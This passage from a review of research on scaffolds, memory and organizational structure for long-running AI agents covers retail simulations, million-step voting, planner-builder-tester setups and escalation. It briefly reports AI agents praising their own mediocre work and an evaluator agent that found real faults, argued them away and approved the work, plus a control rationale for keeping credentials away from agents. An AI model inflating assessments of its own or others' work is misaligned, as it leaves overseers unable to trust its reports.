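
Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RetailBench*, tested another feature of scaffolds, the rules for when an agent may change its plans. Their agents ran a simulated supermarket and could save notes from one day to the next. In the team's own scaffold, the agent starts each day by studying the results and may revise its strategy, but cannot buy or sell anything. It then acts, and cannot change the strategy until the next day. The team compared this with scaffolds that had the agent reflect after every action or once a day, and with one that separates planning from action but has no daily limit on strategy changes.

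Three models ran on all four scaffolds in the easiest version of the supermarket. They stayed in business for an average of 63 days on the team's scaffold, 59 with daily reflection, 54 with separate planning and 53 with reflection after every action. These results are poor. An agent that did nothing would have lasted about 45 days, because the shop began with 10,000 in cash, paid 250 a day in rent and closed after five missed payments in a row. A fixed policy written by the researchers lasted 180 days, although it could use information hidden from the agents.

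The team's scaffold leads daily reflection only because of GPT-5.2, which lasted 81 days on the team's scaffold and 64 with daily reflection. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 both lasted a few days longer with daily reflection. GPT-5.2's average also equals its maximum on all four scaffolds, which would be unlikely over the three runs the paper describes and suggests that it was run only once on each.

The idea behind the scaffold is still plausible. Zhang and colleagues found that agents often changed products and suppliers from day to day, even in stable conditions. People in Lurie and Swaminathan's inventory experiments had a similar weakness when they saw results more often.

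### Tasks that depend on earlier sessions

Tests of memory should include tasks that an agent cannot complete without it. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 701 such tasks, each with an average of about seven linked parts. In a shopping task, an agent might buy a television in one session and have to choose a stand that fits it in a later one. In a travel task, a new member of a group might ask for a better hotel than the one an earlier traveler chose.

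He et al. compared agents that kept a long context, agents that searched their past text and agents with separate memory systems. All of them completed few tasks, even though such agents score close to the maximum on tests of recalling old conversations. It is easier for an agent to answer a question about a television than to remember to consider its size when buying a stand for it. Similarly, Luna could find its employee handbook when prompted but did not apply the lateness rule.

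These tasks can also be too hard to show which kind of memory is best. *Harness the Memory* (2026) compared several kinds on the same small model, Qwen3-8B. On 270 travel tasks, every method scored between 2.6% and 4.0%, even with credit for partly meeting the travelers' wishes. If a model can't plan a trip even when given all the facts, better memory can't help much.

### Why the results differ

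The studies changed different things, and only some of the comparisons can show what a scaffold contributes.

| Test | What the researchers changed | What they kept the same | Length of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | The model, or how much history it saw | The memory tools | Up to 2,000 messages |
| Vending-Bench 2 | The model | The business and its tools | One simulated year |
| *MerchantBench* | The model, or the whole scaffold | The shop and its 26 tools | One simulated year |
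| *Beyond pass@1* | The model, or whether it had a scratchpad | The other tools and the limits | Up to 50 or 70 steps |
| *RetailBench* | The model, or when it could change plans | The shop and the daily notes | Mostly 50 to 80 simulated days |
| *MemoryArena* | The type of agent and memory | The linked tasks | About 57 steps on average |

Khanal and colleagues made the cleanest comparison because they added one memory tool and changed nothing else in the scaffold, but their agents had little need for the tool. In *MerchantBench*, agents needed some memory to get through the simulated year, but both scaffolds provided it, and the richer scaffold differed in many other ways. *MerchantBench* is therefore good evidence that the choice of scaffold matters over a simulated year, but not that better memory produced the 53.3% gain.

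*Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory systems, warns that researchers can easily confuse better memory with the other benefits of a scaffold. A scaffold may improve results because it presents files and tools more conveniently, even if the agent remembers nothing more. The survey recommends measuring separately whether information lasts, whether the agent retrieves it and whether the agent updates it.

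The timing of notes may also matter. *FutureSim* (2026) tests agents on forecasting world events over many simulated days. Its scaffold makes the agent update its notes before the next day begins or when its context is nearly full. Its designers added this rule because agents that put off summarizing lost evidence to compaction and then kept rediscovering the same facts. In *MerchantBench*, even the plain scaffold reminded agents to save their notes before it cut their history, so comparing its scaffolds doesn't show how much such reminders help.

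A better experiment would run the *MerchantBench* shop with the same model, instructions and limit on total text each time, and cut the history at the same points. One group of agents would have a memory file and a second group would not. A third group could lose the file on day 180, which would show whether they still depended on it. If they did better after losing it, the file had probably preserved mistakes like Claude's.

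Such an experiment would need many more runs than researchers have made so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ between two scaffolds, when results vary from run to run with standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of runs needed on each is roughly

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

For Qwen3.7-Max on the richer scaffold, the standard deviation was 55% of the average. If results varied that much on both scaffolds, a researcher would need about 20 runs on each to detect a 50% difference, but *MerchantBench* had three.

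## Can organizational design replace coherence within the model?

In *MerchantBench*, agents earned more with a richer scaffold, and in Vending-Bench 2, better models earned more with the same tools. Scaffolds and models both matter, but researchers disagree about how much one can substitute for the other.

Some think structure can substitute for coherence. If the steps are small and something checks each one, a forgetful model can complete long tasks, just as a grocery chain can survive its managers' mistakes. Others think structure only complements coherence, because a procedure is useful only to an agent that can tell when and how to apply it. Still others expect better models to make most structure unnecessary, since developers add much of it to work around weaknesses that later models lack.

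### A million steps without a mistake

The best evidence that organizational design can replace coherence within the model comes from a system called MAKER. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. In an earlier study, leading models that worked through the whole puzzle alone began to fail at around six disks, which takes 63 moves.

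MAKER makes a fresh call to the model for every move. Each call receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. A call made after half a million moves receives no other information about them.

The system repeats each call until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability $p$, and all its wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

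$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

A model that is wrong once in a thousand moves would make about 1,050 mistakes over the whole puzzle without voting. If the winning move must lead by $k=2$ votes, the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves, and the chance of a flawless run is 35%. With $k=3$, the error rate falls to about one in a billion, and the chance rises to 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per move.

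Meyerson and colleagues used $k=3$ and GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and the system solved the puzzle without error. Voting fails when errors are correlated, so the system also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since such answers often came from confused reasoning. In two trial runs of the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times, so the errors were close to independent. Even so, one move in the full puzzle took 18 rounds of voting.

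Passing the strategy and the position from call to call kept the work coherent over a million steps, though no single call was coherent for that long. People who think organizational design can replace coherence within the model would predict this result. But people wrote the strategy into the instructions, so the main experiment tested only execution (carrying out a plan), which Meyerson and colleagues distinguish from insight (finding one).

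Running a shop involves few steps like these. In the puzzle, the next move depends only on the position of the 20 disks, which fits in a short message, whereas the right reply to a customer in March may depend on a promise made in January. Each move in the puzzle also has one correct answer, so software can count identical votes. Ten agents replying to an angry customer would write ten different emails, so there would be no identical votes to count.

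Voting also lowers accuracy when a model usually gets a step wrong. In Vending-Bench, agents often assumed that goods had arrived because the expected delivery date had come. If an agent makes that mistake 60% of the time, voting with $k=3$ gives the right answer only 23% of the time, compared with 40% for a single agent.

Some of a shop's work, such as copying totals from invoices, comes in small steps with checkable answers, and structure can help considerably with it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4 mini. With the best scaffold, the mini model beat the larger GPT-5.4, which had no scaffold, on all four benchmarks. The AI-built scaffolds still did worse than a human-designed one where the reasoning was harder to turn into fixed steps.

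### A planner, a builder and a tester

Anthropic tried a scaffold that looks more like a small firm. A planner turns a short request into a detailed product description. A generator builds the product, and an evaluator tests it in a browser as a user would.

In one comparison, the request was a single sentence asking for a program for making retro video games. The planner expanded it into 16 features, spread over ten rounds of work, or sprints. Its instructions were to be ambitious but leave out technical details, because a mistake in them could spread through everything built later. Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on the criteria for finishing it. The third sprint had 27. If any of the evaluator's scores fell below a threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults.

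A single agent given the same sentence produced a program that looked reasonable at first, but the characters in its games did not respond to the player. The game from the three-agent scaffold was playable, although a character could sink into a platform and a wall blocked part of the level. Using the scaffold also cost over 20 times as much. This was one comparison, judged by the developer who had built the scaffold. The single agent never had the same budget, so Anthropic can't tell how much of the improvement came from the division of labor and how much from the extra computing.

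The developer had separated the evaluator from the generator because agents tended to praise their own work, even when it was plainly mediocre. The evaluator was also too lenient. In early runs, it found real faults, reasoned that they were unimportant and approved the work anyway. The developer read its logs for judgments he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, and it took several rounds before the grading was reasonable. He found it much easier to correct the evaluator this way than to make the generator critical of its own work. But the scaffold's standards then came partly from a person supervising the evaluator.

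Several parts soon became unnecessary. Claude Opus 4.5 did not need context resets. With Opus 4.6, the developer also removed the sprints, and the generator worked coherently for more than two hours without them. The evaluator then checked the work only toward the end of a run. The developer kept the planner because without it the generator built programs with fewer features.

The evaluator was still useful on hard projects. When the newer scaffold built a music program for $124, the evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button did not record anything. Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the model can do reliably alone, but is overhead for easier tasks.

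This experience partly supports the view that structure will disappear, but it supports the complementary view more strongly. Better models made some parts unnecessary, and the developer then gave the models harder work, for which other parts still helped. He expects the useful combinations to change as models improve, rather than become fewer.

### Will better models make structure unnecessary?

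The choice of scaffold has come to matter less on at least one well-known test, SWE-bench, in which agents fix real software bugs. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that success with Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, but with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The later comparison covers fewer scaffolds, and scores near the top have less room to differ, so the narrowing is probably somewhat exaggerated. Each bug also takes only hours to fix, so the results may not hold for work that lasts months.

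A small difference in average scores can hide larger differences on individual tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. For both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, each task was solvable with at least one scaffold, but no scaffold solved them all. The study concludes that the effects of model and scaffold can't be cleanly separated. The scaffold limits which approaches are available, and the model determines how well the agent uses them.

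Some researchers would rather train the model itself to do long tasks. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *KLong* that memory and context tools can help an agent but do not improve its own ability to handle such tasks. They trained an open model, also called KLong, to reproduce research papers, a job that can take about 12 hours and produces far more text than fits in the model's context.

KLong first learned from thousands of successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because these runs were too long to train on whole, Liu and colleagues cut them into overlapping pieces and put the task and the paper at the start of each. This raised the model's average run from 115 turns to 733 and its score from 38.6 to 55.9. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, raising the time limit from two hours to four and then six, and its score reached 62.6. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model almost ten times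 KLong's size, scored 51.3, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 69.8.

These results show that training can make a model more persistent and more successful on one kind of long task. There is less evidence that the ability carries over to other work. After the final stage of training, KLong fixed 314 of 500 software bugs, up from 304, and completed 8 of 48 hard command-line tasks, up from 7. Both gains could be due to chance. KLong still relied on a scaffold, which required it to read the paper and prevented it from ending the task early.

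Other structure exists to limit an agent's power, and better models do not make it obsolete. In its Managed Agents service, Anthropic keeps passwords and access keys out of the environment where an agent's code runs. Giving the agent keys with narrow permissions would have assumed that the model could do little harm with them, and that assumption becomes less safe as models improve. Similarly, a grocery chain does not let even its most talented manager both approve payments and reconcile the bank account, partly because a talented manager would be better at hiding theft.

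### Organizations designed for machines

Even if agents need structure, they may not need the structure of a human office. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should borrow from organization science but adapt what they borrow. An organizational principle, in their sense, is any procedure that coordinates work and processes information. They call a principle $H$ constructive if a system $S$ performs better with it, on average over a set of tasks, than with a baseline principle $H_0$:

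$$\mathbb{E}[R(S;H)] > \mathbb{E}[R(S;H_0)]$$

where $R$ measures performance. By this standard, a manager agent has to earn its place by improving results, however natural it looks on an organization chart.

Xian and colleagues point out that agents can share one long-term memory, which has no exact equivalent in firms, but do not consistently keep to their assigned roles over a long exchange. They also turn the habits of high-reliability organizations into engineering methods. For instance, they translate a preoccupation with failure into a training reward that depends mainly on whether a whole program runs, and less on whether each step looked right. They describe these ideas as preliminary.

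In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Canhui Liu (2026) calls groups of agents a partial analogue of human organizations. Like firms, they divide work, coordinate it and repeat routines. But prompts, memory and permissions hold the agents together, whereas a firm also depends on motivation, trust and moral responsibility. Liu's main concept is contextual transaction cost, the cost of keeping information usable as it passes between agents, including handovers, information lost in summaries, and checking. Another agent is worth adding only if the gains from specialization, parallel work, diversity and verification exceed this cost plus the costs of computing and oversight.

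In Canhui Liu's simulation of 8,000 invented tasks, pipelines, hierarchies and committees all did worse than a single agent, while a shared workspace and a system that chose a structure to suit each task did better. This is weak evidence, because the simulation built in a penalty for handovers and the main score penalized them again. Liu also ran real models on a few small tasks. With commercial models, a single agent averaged 92.0 for quality and a shared workspace 94.1, but with only 12 runs of each, the difference could easily be chance. The shared workspace also had about ten times the coordination overhead.

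A larger experiment gives better evidence that imitating an office can backfire. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, ran about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations in which the agent had to follow a company's written policy. They compared a single agent with a team of three: an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that looked up and changed records, and a policy advisor that answered questions about the rules.

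The team's success rate was an average of 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The team made no fewer wrongful changes to the records, although preventing them was the main reason to have a team. Kim and colleagues' rule of thumb is that teams help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time. Two of the comparisons met that condition, and the team did worse in both, by 13 and 22 points. With no limit on its budget, the team at best matched the single agent while producing 5.5 times as much text.

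The team was seriously handicapped, though, because the orchestrator never saw descriptions of the tools it was giving orders about. When it ordered a change to a record, the database agent failed to carry out the order exactly as written about three quarters of the time. Yang and Shi had prepared a fix but did not run the full experiment with it, so the result is stronger evidence against this particular team than against specialization in general.

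### What scaffolds reproduce

The table summarizes how far current scaffolds reproduce the mechanisms that keep people competent.

| Mechanism among people | In agent scaffolds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedures | Reproduced | The scaffold can supply the exact text every time |
| Authority limits | Reproduced | Software can block an action even if the agent has forgotten the rule |
| Habit and tacit skill | Partly | Training gives general skill, but daily work does not change the model |
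| Handovers | Partly | Notes carry facts, but the next session can rarely question the last one |
| Institutional memory | Partly | Storage is easy, but agents miss records or trust false ones |
| Reconciliation and audits | Partly | Software compares digital records cheaply, but people must count stock |
| Escalation | Partly | Fixed triggers work, but agents misjudge their own uncertainty |
| Feedback and coaching | Partly | Saved lessons help only when the feedback is reliable |
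| Managers | Partly | A manager agent can set targets, but may miss the same faults as its workers |
| Independent colleagues | Partly | Different models still share many errors |
| Unprompted noticing | Partly | A second model can watch the text, but not the shop |
| Personal stakes | Missing | An agent has no wage, job or reputation to lose |

*KUPAS MASTER* (2026) describes an attempt to give agents tacit skill by turning the experience of master practitioners into procedures. Each procedure contains rules, good practices, examples of what not to do, and unusual cases in which the agent should pause. The procedures are more complete than an ordinary manual, but they still cover only what an expert or interviewer thought to record.

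Because an agent has nothing to lose, firms have to make a person bear the consequences if its work is wrong. Canhui Liu recommends specifying which of the agents' results may enter people's work, what evidence must come with them, and which person remains accountable. In the grocery chain, an area manager might sign for the agent's monthly accounts and lose a bonus if they turn out to be false. The manager would then have a reason to check the accounts, but would also need enough time to do so.

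Independent colleagues are easier to approximate, because their independence can come from having separate evidence, such as a clerk's own count of the crates, as well as from having a different mind.

Unprompted noticing depends partly on remembering to do something later, which psychologists call prospective memory. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) gave language models a problem to solve along with an instruction about the form of their answer. The models followed the instruction 2% to 21% less often than when they had no problem to solve. Compliance fell most for instructions about how to end an answer and hardly at all for instructions to avoid something. An agent might similarly remember never to sell below cost but forget to log a late arrival after dealing with the morning's deliveries.

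*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba that shows the harm of noticing a problem too late. When software passed a customer's chat to a person because the agent had reached a technical limit, the chat took 19% longer than one handled entirely by people, but the service was about as good. When the software passed the chat on only after the customer was upset, the chat took 41% longer and the person was much less able to restore the quality of service. Some workers watched the chats and stepped in before the software alerted them.

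### Who knows when to look?

An important objection to substitution is that every mechanism needs someone to trigger it. A memory file helps only if the agent opens it, and a rule helps only if the agent recognizes that it applies. Luna, for example, had written a lateness policy but did not use it. Adding a rule about when to consult the rules doesn't solve this, because the agent has to remember that rule too.

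A scaffold can avoid some of this by acting at a fixed event, so that the agent doesn't have to decide. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested this on 25 games from ARC-AGI-3 whose rules agents have to work out by playing. The agents were instructed to restart a game after losing, and normally not before. In one version, the agent decided when to restart. In another, it was forbidden to restart, and a short script did so whenever the agent lost.

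The script added no new information, but scores rose in all four combinations of model and reasoning effort. The score rose from 34.9% to 45.9% with GPT-5.5 at high effort, and from 91.0% to 93.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort. The script closed 34% to 60% of the gap between the general agent and one with a scaffold designed for these games.

Extra computing may explain part of the gain. The cost almost tripled with GPT-5.5 at high effort, but rose by only 5% with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort. The results still count against the strongest version of the objection, because agents that already knew the rule did better when they no longer had to decide when to use it. The results also support the view that structure will matter less, because the gap to the specialized scaffold shrank from 18 points with the weaker setup to 7 with the stronger one.

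The same approach can remind an agent of stored lessons. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a scaffold that can pause an action that would change something, show the agent relevant lessons, and have it decide again. A shop's scaffold could do this for every dismissal, refund or large order.

Showing an agent the right text does not ensure that the agent uses it well. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), agents with written skills misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of cases. Often the guidance was sensible, but the agent followed it mechanically or overlooked a condition.

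Escalation is harder to automate because the decision depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) compares the cost of an error, $c_w$, with the cost of a person's time, $c_\ell$. If the agent is wrong with probability $q$, and the person would get the case right, the agent should escalate when

$$q\,c_w > c_\ell$$

If a wrong refund costs the shop $200 and asking the manager costs $10, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of error is above 5%. An agent that is wrong 10% of the time but estimates 3% will keep cases it should escalate. The study found that models' estimates were often too high or too low, and that escalation rates varied widely between models. Software can apply the formula correctly and still make the wrong choice if the agent's estimate of $q$ is wrong.

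A simple calculation shows how far triggers can make up for poor judgment. Suppose fixed triggers cover a share $f$ of the moments when an agent ought to consult a record, apply a rule or ask for help, and the agent notices a share $r$ of the others by itself. The share it misses is

$$(1-f)(1-r)$$

If triggers cover 80% of these moments and the agent notices half of the rest, it misses 10%. The developer can halve that by extending the triggers to 90%, or by using a model that notices 75% of the rest. Structure and judgment can therefore partly replace each other. In the Towers of Hanoi, $f$ is 1, because every move has the same form and the scaffold supplies everything the model needs. But nobody can list every such moment in a shop, and those left over are likely to be the strangest, so an agent may notice fewer of them than its performance on ordinary cases suggests.
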